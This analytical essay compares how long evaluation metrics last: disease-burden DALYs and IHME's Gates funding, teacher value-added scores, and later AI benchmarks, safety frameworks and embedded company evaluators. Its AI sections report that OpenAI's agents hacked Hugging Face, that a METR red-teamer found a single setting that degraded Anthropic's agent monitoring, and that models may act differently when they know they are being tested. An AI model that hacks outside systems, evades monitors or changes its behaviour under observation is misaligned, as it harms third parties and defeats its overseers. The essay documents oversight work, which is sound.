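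DALYs = years lost to early death + (years lived with the condition × disability weight)

The weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. Suppose a woman develops a lung disease at 46 and dies of it at 56, when her remaining life expectancy would have been 36 years according to a standard table. If the disease has a weight of 0.2, her ten years of illness count as 10 × 0.2 = 2 lost years, and the total is 36 + 2 = 38 DALYs.

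The original version of the measure also discounted future years at 3% a year, much as economists discount future money. A year lost t years from now counted as e^(−0.03t) of a year, so the woman's 36 lost years shrank to (1 − e^(−0.03 × 36))/0.03, or about 22. A separate adjustment gave less weight to years in childhood and old age.

Discounting affects which diseases look worst. Without discounting, a newborn's death counts as 92 lost years, based on the life expectancy the World Health Organization (WHO) now uses as its standard. That is 2.6 times the woman's 36. With discounting, the newborn's death counts as about 31 years, only 1.4 times her 22. A health ministry could therefore give infant deaths much higher priority without discounting than with it. According to *History of global burden of disease assessment at the World Health Organization* (Mathers, 2020), the researchers behind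 the measure dropped discounting and age weights for the study they released in 2012, and WHO followed.

The disability weights also depend on judgement. Researchers set them by asking people how bad various health states are, and must first decide whether to ask doctors or the general public. Since the 2012 study they have relied on surveys of the public.

### The measure came before the money

In 1992 the World Bank commissioned a study of the global burden of disease for its 1993 World Development Report, which recommended packages of cost-effective treatment. Christopher Murray of Harvard and Alan Lopez of WHO led the study, with help from more than 100 scientists. They estimated the health lost to over 100 diseases and injuries in eight regions of the world. Mental disorders and road accidents ranked among the leading causes, which surprised officials who were used to death statistics.

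Murray and Lopez wanted to separate measurement from campaigning. *Metric partnerships* (Tichenor and Sridhar, 2020) explains that, until then, separate WHO programmes had estimated the toll of their own diseases and tended to overestimate it. The World Bank, WHO, the Rockefeller Foundation and the Edna McConnell Clark Foundation supported a revised study in 1997.

According to The Nation, Bill Gates later recalled learning from the 1993 study that 12 million children died each year, and that a fairly small number of preventable diseases caused most of the problem. The disease burden measure thus helped shape the Gates Foundation's priorities years before the foundation set up an institute to produce it.

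WHO adopted the measure in 1998, when its new director-general, Gro Harlem Brundtland, hired Murray. Two years later it used the estimates in a ranking of countries' health systems. Governments with low scores complained, and some commentators said the ranking had a pro-market bias and others said it had a Marxist one. Murray left in 2003 after Brundtland's departure, but WHO staff under Mathers kept updating the estimates and extended them to 192 countries. They also produced software for governments that wanted to do their own studies. It was preloaded with WHO's figures for the country, which a national team could replace with local data one disease at a time.

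So the Gates Foundation didn't choose the DALY over rival measures at the start. It chose who would calculate it, and on what scale.

### An institute in Seattle

After leaving WHO, Murray argued that the organisation had a conflict of interest, because its departments compiled the same health statistics that were used to judge their work. Governments also pressed it to accept flattering figures. WHO staff disagreed. Boerma, Mathers and Abou-Zahr (2010), in *WHO and Global Health Monitoring*, pointed to WHO's constitutional mandate, its accountability to member states and its ability to link global monitoring with countries' own records.

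Mathers, who cleared WHO's statistics for over a decade, concedes part of Murray's case. He says some departments interpreted data to show progress, while others preferred high numbers that would attract money, and that governments large and small asked for changes. He recalls only one occasion when senior managers did not fully support him against such pressure. In that case, WHO had no data of its own for the country and was using a figure it couldn't fully defend.

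In 2007 the foundation backed Murray with $105 million over ten years to found the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington, with the state of Washington as co-founder. The Nation quotes Gates as saying the aim was "to make sure that everybody views this as the definitive source of information."

According to GeekWire, the foundation gave another $210 million in 2016 for the building that now houses the institute. The Gates Foundation's *IHME Announcement* (2017) describes a further grant of $279 million. The foundation's *University of Washington Foundation* (2026) records a commitment in July 2026 of $540.3 million over 126 months. Including the founding grant, the four grants total more than $1.1 billion. Not adjusted for inflation, the latest provides about $51 million a year, nearly five times the annual rate of the founding grant.

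The foundation also influenced what the institute produced. *In the eye of the beholder* describes IHME's main output as the standardised, internationally comparable data that the foundation needs for its own investment decisions. Tichenor and Sridhar add that the foundation required a new edition of the burden study every year. Each edition recalculates the series back to 1990, so a country's figures may change because of new methods as well as changes in people's health. For example, IHME left American deaths from prescription opioids out of one edition and put them back in the next. Its estimate of global deaths from opioid dependence rose from 86,200 to 109,500, almost entirely because of this correction.

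### The quarrel with WHO

WHO began as a partner in the institute's first study. Nine of the 15 original core scientific team members, including Mathers, came from outside IHME. But five of the outsiders left around 2011 and 2012 because, Mathers says, IHME refused them access to primary data and a say in crucial methods. WHO staff couldn't put their names to results they couldn't check, and WHO didn't endorse the study. WHO later renamed its own series the Global Health Estimates to prevent confusion.

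The two sides sometimes disagreed by very large amounts, as these figures from Mathers and from Tichenor and Sridhar show:

| Quantity | IHME | WHO or other UN bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Malaria deaths, 2010 | 1,238,000 | 655,000 |
| Malaria deaths at age five and over, 2010 | 524,000 | 91,700 |
| Pneumonia deaths under age five, 2010 | 850,000 | 1,400,000 |
| All deaths at ages 5–14, 2010 | 817,000 | 1,440,000 |
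| Births, 2016 | 129 million | 138 million |

Much of the malaria gap came from verbal autopsies, in which interviewers ask relatives about a dead person's symptoms and researchers infer the cause. Many illnesses cause fever, so the estimate of adult malaria deaths depends heavily on how researchers classify fevers that nobody diagnosed. By 2013 IHME's estimate had fallen to 855,000, still well above WHO's, according to *The World Health Organization and global health estimates*.

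The two sides' estimates of maternal deaths in 2008 were close, at 342,900 and 358,000. Their estimates for 1990 differed much more, so they disagreed about how far maternal mortality had fallen.

Tichenor and Sridhar suggest that the foundation's commitment to eradicating malaria may have influenced IHME's high count. A general bias of this kind is less likely given the other estimates, since the foundation also cares a great deal about vaccine-preventable childhood diseases and IHME's figure for pneumonia was about 40% lower than WHO's. The foundation was concerned enough about the differences to convene the two groups. Participants recommended running both groups' methods while leaving out different types of data, which would have shown where the gaps came from. This never happened because IHME wouldn't share its datasets or software. Mathers is not a neutral source, but his account suggests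 that even IHME's main funder didn't get every check it wanted.

Relations between IHME and WHO improved, at least formally. In 2015 they agreed to share more data, and in 2018 they agreed to work towards a single burden study. By then WHO's director-general was Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, who had sat on IHME's founding board. Their methods had also started to converge. WHO borrowed one of IHME's modelling techniques for homicide rates and took most of its figures on years lived with disability from IHME, with some revisions, so WHO's estimates were only a partial check on IHME's.

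### What critics object to, and the replies

Tichenor and Sridhar mainly object that the foundation finances the measurement of its own success. It pays for the burden study, is one of WHO's largest donors, and funds campaigns against many of the diseases the study measures. Governments can comment on WHO's estimates before publication, usually for a month, but they have no such formal review of IHME's estimates.

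Research on malaria bed nets illustrates the danger. Where records of malaria deaths were missing, IHME estimated them partly from the number of nets that agencies had distributed. A 2015 study used these estimates to argue that an aid programme's nets saved lives. In such a model, delivering nets can lower the estimated deaths even if the nets stay in a warehouse. The foundation funded both IHME and the Global Fund, whose aid the study evaluated. Eran Bendavid, who co-wrote the study, told The Nation that the circularity was a real problem for his paper. IHME said it didn't police how people used its estimates.

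Mahajan (2019) argues in *The IHME in the Shifting Landscape of Global Health Metrics* that IHME's rise has sidelined WHO and may be eroding poorer states' ability to understand their problems on their own terms. A ministry that sees a finished estimate for its country may decide it needn't pay for a proper register of deaths. Molenaar (2026) argues in *Who Pays and Who Counts in Global Health?* that global health data reflect their funders' priorities, and seldom those of the local people who collect or use the data.

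The World Bank considered using IHME's figures for an index of countries' investment in health and education, then produced its own. A member of its team explained that finance ministers wouldn't recognise numbers that came largely from models. Filling gaps in the data with estimates would also have taken away one of the Bank's arguments for collecting better data, and progress would have been hard to track because the method changed every year.

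IHME replies that people tend to treat a missing estimate as a sign that there is no problem. The argument is serious because fewer than half of the world's roughly 60 million annual deaths have a medical record that gives a cause. A government that waited for complete records would have to set its health budget for years without cause-of-death estimates. There is also little evidence that global estimates discourage national record-keeping. Shiffman and Shawar (2020), in *Strengthening accountability of the global health metrics enterprise*, say only that the estimates might do so.

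Shiffman and Shawar have used the estimates themselves and accept that global health metrics are a public good, but they object to the conditions under which people judge those metrics. If critics and supporters had similar resources, the metrics could succeed or fail according to their usefulness. But the supporters include the foundation and *The Lancet*, the most widely read journal in global health, while critics have little money and publish mainly in specialist journals of anthropology and sociology. *The Lancet* benefits too, because other researchers often cite the burden papers. Some potential critics also depend on the foundation. A UNICEF official told Mahajan that criticising IHME in public might endanger millions of dollars for polio campaigns in Afghanistan and Pakistan.

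Richard Horton, the editor of *The Lancet*, defends the relationship, arguing that publication lets scientists inspect IHME's work and send in objections, which the journal prints. But the papers can come with 5,000 pages of tables, and the epidemiologist Peter Byass doubted that any reviewer could check them. IHME says that other sources exist for nearly everything it estimates, but its leaders have called the burden study "arguably the de-facto source for global health accounting".

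The complaints about secrecy led to some reform. In 2014 an advisory group to WHO, which included Murray, set up a working party on how researchers should report health estimates. The resulting checklist, the Guidelines for Accurate and Transparent Health Estimates Reporting (GATHER), appeared in 2016. IHME released code and catalogued its sources more fully. Mathers accepts that this made its work considerably more transparent, but says nobody outside IHME can fully replicate even a single result. Many of the cleaned datasets are still private, and few universities or health ministries have enough staff and computing power to replicate the results.

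A well-documented method can still be hard to compete with. *Assembling GHERG* (Rudan, Campbell and colleagues, 2015) proposed that academic groups produce estimates together under the new rules, but as an informal, voluntary network, whereas IHME had hundreds of paid staff.

### Where disease burden stands in 2026

The latest Gates grant will help IHME expand its study from about 925 locations to nearly 5,000, according to the University of Washington (2026). The study has more than 20,000 collaborators in over 150 countries and territories, although Mathers has called the network "window dressing" because members can become co-authors without doing much. Other researchers reuse the data freely. For instance, *Global, regional, and national burden of heart failure and its underlying causes* draws on the study's 2021 edition, which covered 371 diseases and injuries using more than 100,000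 sources.

The DALY still has critics, but they now describe it as the established system. *Escaping the metric-driven governance trap in global health* (2026) calls it and related indicators the "lingua franca" of global health governance, and argues that they mislead policymakers in poorer countries.

The DALY isn't standard everywhere, though. Governments track health under the UN's Sustainable Development Goals largely by death rates, infections and access to care. IHME and WHO both argued unsuccessfully for healthy life expectancy, a measure related to the DALY, as an overall indicator.

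The institute itself also depends on continued support. GeekWire reports that the foundation still provides roughly 60% of IHME's budget, and that the new grant mainly keeps the institute at a steady state. Its staff fell from 469 to 425 in a year. The DALY has already remained in use through a change of main funder, since the World Bank and WHO supported it before Gates did. However, IHME has never operated without funding from the foundation, which plans to close at the end of 2045.

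### Scoring teachers by their pupils' progress

In American schools, the foundation promoted a measure that combined lesson observations with pupils' progress in tests. Analysts often express this progress as a value-added score, an estimate of how much better a teacher's pupils did than the same pupils would have done with an average teacher. They predict each pupil's result from earlier results, and sometimes from facts such as family income, then average the gaps between actual and predicted results. If a class is predicted to average 500 points and averages 506, the teacher's raw score is +6.

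A class's results also depend on luck. Suppose pupils' results typically differ from the predictions by 15 points for reasons unrelated to the teacher. For a class of 25, the average then has a standard error of 15/√25 = 3 points, so an exactly average teacher would score at least 3 points above or below zero about a third of the time. If the true differences between teachers have a standard deviation of 4 points, they account for only 4²/(4² + 3²), or 64%, of the variation in a single year's scores. An analyst would therefore reduce the score of +6 to a best estimate of about +3.8. Averaging three years of scores raises that share to 84%.

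More data can't fix a biased comparison. If a head teacher regularly gives one teacher the pupils with troubles at home, and earlier test results don't capture those troubles, that teacher will be underrated every year.

The foundation's Measures of Effective Teaching study, which began in 2009, addressed this problem. About 3,000 teachers in large urban districts volunteered. Researchers collected their value-added scores, surveyed their pupils, and asked trained observers to rate videos of their lessons. In the second year, they randomly assigned classes to some teachers. Teachers with better combined scores on these measures from the year before produced larger gains on average, although many pupils didn't stay in their assigned classes.

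This was good evidence that the scores contained information about teachers. It didn't show that schools would improve if they used the scores to set pay or dismiss staff. The foundation was already paying to test this when the study's final results came out in 2013, more than three years after the first districts had signed up.

### The $575 million experiment

The foundation gave grants to three school districts (Memphis, Pittsburgh and Hillsborough County, Florida) and to a group of charter schools in California. Education Week (2018) reports that the districts put up matching funds. Spending reached $575 million between 2009 and 2016, and the foundation supplied $212 million of it, or 37%. The total excludes staff time spent on evaluations, which cost about $73 million in 2014–15 alone.

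The foundation also paid for an independent assessment by RAND and the American Institutes for Research. *Improving Teaching Effectiveness* (Stecher, Holtzman and colleagues, 2018) found that every site adopted a guide for scoring lessons and combined the lesson scores with a measure of pupils' progress. All used the combined score in decisions about hiring, tenure, dismissal, training and pay. But by 2014–15, with minor exceptions, test results, dropout rates and poor minority pupils' access to effective teachers were not dramatically better than at similar sites outside the programme.

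The measure also became less useful for distinguishing between teachers. The 74 (2018), an education news site, reported that the new systems rated almost all teachers highly. New teachers' official scores rose over time at some sites, but the RAND team's value-added scores for them didn't. Experienced teachers' official scores rose in much the same way, so the team concluded that the ratings had become more generous.

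Jay Greene, an education researcher, thinks the RAND summary is too favourable. In Education Next's *The Gates Effective Teaching Initiative Fails to Improve Student Outcomes*, he counts more significant negative effects than positive ones. The negative effects include lower graduation rates in Memphis and the charter schools, though dropout rates fell in Pittsburgh. He expects an analysis combining all sites and years would show harm to test scores, but the RAND team didn't publish one.

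Similar reforms at some of the comparison schools complicate both verdicts. The study partly compared a well-funded version of teacher evaluation with a cheaper one, so it could have missed benefits that both groups shared. Greene answers that hundreds of millions of dollars and extensive expert help should still have made a visible difference. Stecher and colleagues leave several explanations open, including incomplete implementation, too little time and a flawed theory of how evaluation improves teaching.

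Federal money was one reason the reforms had spread so widely. In 2009 the US government launched Race to the Top, a $4.35 billion contest in which states gained points for using pupils' progress to evaluate teachers. From 2011, states that wanted relief from the penalties in No Child Left Behind, the main federal schools law, had to adopt similar evaluation systems. In December 2015 Congress replaced that law with the Every Student Succeeds Act, which ended this requirement and barred the federal education department from dictating how states evaluate teachers.

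The National Council on Teacher Quality, a research and advocacy group, counted 43 states that required evidence of pupils' progress in teacher evaluations in 2015, and 34 in 2019. Most states therefore kept some version of the rule for several years without federal pressure. The Gates Foundation changed course faster. Inside Philanthropy's *It's One of the Biggest Failures Yet in K-12 Philanthropy* notes that Gates had signalled the change in a 2017 speech to urban school leaders, months before the RAND verdict.

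### Why one measure lasted

The burden study mostly ranks diseases, while the school programme ranked people whose pay and jobs depended on the result. The history of disease burden suggests that this difference mattered. When WHO ranked governments' health systems in 2000, it met much the same anger as the school districts did, and it hasn't repeated the ranking. IHME also had far less success with an index that graded governments than with the burden study. In 2018 WHO tried to adopt the index, which measured countries' progress towards universal health coverage, but a UN expert group rejected it because it was too far removed from countries' own data for member states to accept.

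Teachers also had more ways to resist. Many belonged to unions, and they could lobby state legislators or go to court. In Houston, which wasn't one of the Gates sites, teachers challenged scores that a private company had calculated with a secret formula. In 2017 a federal judge let their case proceed because they had no meaningful way to check the results. Health ministries that couldn't replicate IHME's estimates had a similar complaint but no comparable court to hear it. Stecher and colleagues warn reformers not to underestimate the resistance evaluation can provoke when it threatens jobs. The weaker opposition to IHME may partly reflect the critics' dependence on its funder, so it doesn't prove they were satisfied.

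The two programmes faced different kinds of competition. IHME's main rival, WHO, calculated the same kind of measure, so a user who distrusted one source could turn to the other and still use DALYs. The dispute between them therefore threatened the institute more than the method. In schools, the alternative was the older habit of rating nearly everybody as satisfactory. Head teachers could return to that habit by giving generous scores for the lessons they observed, without openly abandoning the new system.

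Disease data were also easier to share than teacher scores. A researcher in any country can download IHME's estimates and compare malaria in Malawi with heart failure in Japan, and each paper that uses the estimates gives other researchers a reason to use them too. A teacher's score had little use outside the district that employed the teacher, partly because states set different tests. The foundation tried to build common infrastructure for schools by funding inBloom, a system for collecting student data, but inBloom closed in 2014 after parents objected to a private organisation holding their children's records.

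The foundation has also supported IHME for longer, with successive long grants since 2007, whereas it funded the school partnerships for about six years. Teacher evaluation might have recovered from its early failures with another decade of money, although the foundation had little reason to provide it after the RAND results. Two programmes are too few to show how much each of these differences contributed.

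The two measures also faced different tests. The foundation promised that teacher evaluation would greatly improve pupils' results, so the RAND team could check whether those results had improved. IHME promises better information, and nobody has compared the health of similar countries with and without its estimates. The Gates Foundation's *Vital Strategies, Inc* (2026) records a $467,592 grant to the nonprofit Vital Strategies to study how public health officials use such estimates in their decisions. The foundation made this grant in July 2026, the same month as the $540 million grant, and it is less than a thousandth of what the foundation committed to producing the estimates.

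## Whether early AI evaluation methods have lasted

The disease burden measure is more than thirty years old and still in use, while most of the benchmarks that AI developers advertise are less than about three years old. General methods, organisations and software have lasted better than these benchmarks.

### The benchmarks developers advertise

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) covers every benchmark that 11 leading developers mentioned when they announced new models in 2025, a total of 231 benchmarks across 139 releases. Of these, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's releases, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. About 60% of the benchmarks dated from 2024 or 2025.

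A few tests were much more popular. AIME 2025 appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, the tenth most frequent benchmark in 24.5%, and the fifteenth in 16%. AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for school pupils, so no funder of AI research had to pay anyone to write the questions. The organisers set new questions every year, so developers can keep using the contest after their models have mastered or memorised an old edition. The 2024 edition was still the fifth most popular benchmark.

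MMLU, the 2020 knowledge test, ranked first among fully open-source models but 35th among closed ones. The merit account would predict something like this, because the strongest closed models had saturated MMLU, while it could probably still show progress in weaker open-source models.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions released in January 2025, fits that account less well. In July, FutureHouse, the maker of LAB-Bench, reported that published research contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. More than 60% of the exam's mentions in announcements came after that report, compared with the roughly half expected if use had been steady over the year, so the criticism evidently didn't reduce the exam's popularity.

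GPQA Diamond was the most popular benchmark among Western developers. Researchers wrote its science questions, which non-experts can't answer even with internet access, to study how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Developers use the scores to advertise their models. The benchmark has spread much further than its use in supervision research, so a funder may not get the use it paid for even if its benchmark becomes standard.

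Companies employ 43.9% of the benchmarks' authors, and universities employ 39.0%. Among benchmarks from 2025 that Western developers used, the shares are 64.5% and 27.9%. Developers wholly or partly created 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' scores, and OpenAI alone created ten. An author's employer isn't always the funder, since a foundation may pay for a university team's work. Still, developers have taken over much of the work of writing the benchmarks on which they report scores.

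None of the 231 benchmarks tests for safety problems. Developers usually report safety results in system cards, which Baack and colleagues left out, so their study doesn't show how quickly tests of dangerous abilities, such as Cybench, come into and fall out of use.

### Short-lived tests from a few institutions

The field looks much more concentrated in the work of Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*. They took a public registry of language-model benchmarks and scored each one by the attention it had received:

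a = log(1 + c) + 0.25 × log(1 + s),

where c is the number of citations and s is the number of stars, a kind of bookmark, that users of the code-sharing site GitHub have given it. With natural logarithms, a benchmark with 1,000 citations and 2,000 stars scores 8.8, and one with a tenth as many of each scores 5.9. Cebrian and colleagues then split each score equally among the authors' institutions. Because ten times the attention raises a score by only about half, an institution gains more from contributing to many benchmarks than from producing one famous one.

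The reported Gini coefficient for the institutions' totals is 0.89. It is 0 if every institution has the same total and close to 1 if a single institution has nearly everything. The leading institution holds 31% of the total, and the top three of 424 hold almost half.

The Gini coefficient of 0.89 is probably too high. A 31% share alone would add 0.31², or 0.096, to the Herfindahl index, yet the paper reports a total of 0.042 in one check and 0.020 in another. The second check also gives a Gini coefficient of 0.675, or as low as 0.578 after adjusting for the benchmarks' ages. A chart of how many benchmarks each country produced shows a coefficient of 0.889, so the 0.89 may describe countries. All of these figures indicate that influence is uneven, but how uneven is uncertain.

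The affiliations are uncertain too. For each author, Cebrian and colleagues gave a language model the paper's title and year and asked it for the author's main institution at the time. "Unknown" ranks seventh among the institutions with the most connections. If the model lacked information about where a junior researcher worked, it may have named a famous institution, which would exaggerate the concentration. Cebrian and colleagues also didn't merge different names for the same institution, which would understate it.

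Highly concentrated influence is compatible with the variety that Baack and colleagues found. If three companies each published ten benchmarks and advertised only their own, every benchmark would have a single user, but three institutions would have produced all of them. The two studies also cover different periods of use. Citations accumulate for years, so an old benchmark can still rank as influential by citation count after developers have stopped mentioning it.

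Google, Microsoft and Stanford have the most connections in the network, and neither METR nor Apollo Research is in the top ten, so the early outside evaluators did not become the main source of general benchmarks. Some researchers have stayed influential longer than their tests. Six of the ten most connected authors worked on MMLU, including Dan Hendrycks, who now directs the Center for AI Safety and helped create Humanity's Last Exam. Percy Liang, whose team received Open Philanthropy's grant for Cybench, is also in the top ten, but he was already prominent in AI evaluation before the grant.

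Benchmark use was consolidating before language models became popular products. In 2021 Bernard Koch and colleagues studied about 130 machine learning research communities, each focused on one type of task. In AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), Koch wrote that these communities had relied on fewer and fewer datasets since 2015, and that many of those datasets were made for a different task. A researcher might know of a more suitable dataset but choose a famous one to make a paper look legitimate. The leading institutions mostly owed their influence to one or two datasets each.

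That study covered academic papers, so comparing it directly with product announcements could mislead. But the difference in setting may explain much of the change. Reviewers can demand a familiar score, as they did with BLEU in machine translation, whereas a company announcing its own model can choose which scores to report.

Cebrian and colleagues also simulated how benchmarks compete. Each new evaluator either publishes a benchmark or picks an existing one, with a chance proportional to its popularity raised to the power of 1.5, less a penalty for overuse. They report that concentration collapsed once as few as one evaluator in 10,000 published something new, almost regardless of the penalty. If so, a late funder could break up a monopoly cheaply. But the result is hard to believe given the formula, because without the penalty a newcomer with one adoption has only about a one in 350,000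 chance of being picked over a rival with 5,000. In practice, new benchmarks gain users more easily than that because the old ones saturate.

### Capability thresholds in company policies and law

The practice of testing models against capability thresholds has lasted longer than many individual tests. Twelve developers published safety policies after the AI Seoul Summit, an international meeting in 2024. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored these policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A complete policy would include a promise that if a model reaches a measurable level of danger, the developer will either have safeguards of a measurable strength or pause.

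The policies scored between 8% (Cohere) and 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A policy that combined the best existing answer to each criterion would have scored 54%. All twelve companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept, and their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. The scores rate written promises, so a careful company with a short policy could score badly.

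Most of the policies also had almost no process for finding dangers outside a fixed list, which tended to include cyberattacks and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Early philanthropic funders wanted to measure several of these dangers. But governments had their own reasons to worry about weapons, so the list might well have looked similar without those funders.

Laws have now made safety frameworks harder for developers to abandon. Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its code of practice, which requires them to give regulators a safety framework. Illinois' SB 315 also requires large developers to publish one, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* explains.

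Neither rule stops a developer from setting weak thresholds. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, so a developer can reduce its legal risk by promising less. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments between versions without a clear justification. Commitments to outside testing are also loose. OpenAI commits to it "when available and feasible", and Anthropic and Google DeepMind commit to it "as appropriate".

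Lawmakers have preserved the general method of threshold testing and left most of the details to developers. Philanthropists may have helped start threshold testing by supporting METR's early work, but it no longer depends on their money.

### From testing models to inspecting companies

In 2026 outside evaluators began to study how developers use and supervise AI internally, as well as what their models can do. OpenAI had let outsiders test early versions of its models before release since GPT-4. According to OpenAI, these tests for GPT-5 covered scheming, hacking and planning laboratory work, and included METR's time horizon.

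Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a nearly finished model is not enough, because the model may already have caused harm inside the company, the danger may depend on the company's controls, and the model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

Suppose a developer's agents carry out a million tasks a day and do something harmful in 100 of them. If a monitor covers 99% of the tasks and catches 90% of the harmful acts in those tasks, about 11 go unnoticed. If a software error reduces its coverage to 50%, about 55 go unnoticed. The model would get the same score on a capability test in both cases.

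In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. The staff member found that changing a single setting caused Anthropic's software to misclassify an agent's activity, which made monitoring much less likely. This error would have been hard to find without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems.

METR had also started reviewing developers' written arguments. METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument about the risk that its models could cause a catastrophe while automating research. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The report examined the risk from AI agents inside these companies over a fixed period, whether or not the companies were about to release anything.

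After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They couldn't question the model involved, and they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Developers promised deeper access in September. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive access like an employee's, and that SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture were also working as evaluators. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups that would work with the company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give the lengths of two of these projects.

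| Group at OpenAI | What it examines | Planned length |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developer's control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, then its monitoring | Not stated |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks |
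| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Not stated |

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) illustrates the new method. It proposes that a developer state why its system is safe and that evaluators then try to verify or disprove each claim. One claim at OpenAI is that training did not reward models for undermining human control. To check it, Apollo will examine training data and successive versions of the models, and run its own tests.

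Critics think OpenAI has offered much less than its chief executive promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

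OpenAI also has some control over what the public learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms. Apollo can't publish something an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may disclose the refusal. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable.

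Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's project looks more like contract work because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators have no other significant business with the company they assess and accept no payment that depends on their findings. These conditions could exclude some commercial evaluators.

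Company inspections need not replace threshold testing. A developer still has to know whether a model can help someone build a weapon, and evaluators inside a company can run that test too. But few people can do either job. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that evaluation organisations may have to move staff away from pre-release testing, at least until they can hire more. The most experienced outside evaluators could then give less attention to threshold testing, even though it is now expected under current laws.

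### What evaluators did when their funding changed

Developers have mostly chosen familiar organisations for the new method. METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and two of the four groups at OpenAI, METR and Apollo, had early support from Open Philanthropy. This fits the idea that having access helps an organisation gain more. But access is not limited to that early group, since Accenture and Goodfire also gained it.

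Large changes in funding can help show whether these organisations' methods depended on their funders. When FTX collapsed in 2022, the Alignment Research Center, which then included METR's team, said it would return a $1.25 million grant from the FTX Foundation. The team kept working, and before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. But the centre still had Open Philanthropy's support, so this case is as weak a test as the survival of the wider AI safety community.

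METR's funding changed again in 2024, when it won support from the Audacious Project, but it kept testing how well agents complete long tasks. It began reviewing companies' risk reports later, and it lists its first review of an Anthropic report on sabotage in October 2025, a year after it announced the Audacious grant. Anthropic's willingness to share internal information probably mattered more to this new work than any donor, although METR's donors may have influenced the work in ways outsiders can't see.

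Apollo changed both its funding and its methods in 2026. Apollo Research (2024) described research on models' inner workings and tests of the abilities a model would need for deception. Apollo took investors' money in January 2026 and began working inside OpenAI that November. The investment more plausibly explains the monitoring product Apollo sells than its work inside OpenAI, since investors expect a return. The work inside OpenAI continues Apollo's original interest in scheming and became possible because OpenAI offered access.

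There is no clear case of an evaluator changing its method because its funder changed. But the evidence comes from a few organisations that survived. It excludes any group that lost its main funder and closed, or that never found a funder for a different method.

### Inspect, a free program from the UK government

Software can last even when evaluators change what they test. Inspect, which the UK institute released in May 2024, handles tasks that almost every evaluation needs. It sends problems to a model, gives an agent tools and a sealed-off computer to work on, records each step and calculates the score. Evaluators can swap in a new model or benchmark without rewriting the rest of the code.

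Several evaluators with early philanthropic support have adopted Inspect, which was built by a government. Apollo announced in late 2024 that it would use Inspect, and Epoch AI runs many of its benchmarks on it. METR had built a rival program called Vivaria but switched to Inspect within a few years.

Switching to a different evaluation program takes work. An evaluator with 200 tasks that needs half a day to convert each one would spend 100 working days on conversion. It may also have to retest old models, because the new program can change an agent's score by giving it different tools or time limits. Running ten old models six times on each task would take 12,000 runs. Software that converts tasks automatically would reduce the conversion work but not the retesting, and developers may have withdrawn some of the old models.

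The effort of switching now protects Inspect from rivals, as do its shared tasks and trained users. But anyone can copy and modify its code for free, so dissatisfied users can change the program without abandoning it. The same program can also run many different tests, which makes lock-in to Inspect less worrying than lock-in to a benchmark that measures the wrong thing. Inspect does favour tests in which a model answers questions or carries out tasks on a computer. It is of little use to evaluators who interview a developer's employees or study the effects of AI on a workplace.

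Apollo had already adopted Inspect when Open Philanthropy, in its 2025 call, encouraged applicants to make their benchmarks compatible with such software. Open Philanthropy was therefore reinforcing a choice that a government and other evaluators had made first.

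## Whether shared funding has kept other methods out

Tests of bias and other social effects exist but are not a routine part of releasing a model, and Open Philanthropy's 2023 call for benchmarks excluded tests of fairness. If concentrated funding has kept useful methods out of AI evaluation, those methods probably include tests of social impact.

### What developers report and what outsiders test

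*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) covers 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 later sources. Outsiders produced 211 of the later sources and developers 17. In the other 20, developers compared their own models with rivals'. The study looks at seven subjects: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. Each report received a score for each subject, from 0 (no mention) to 3 (enough detail to understand the test and its result).

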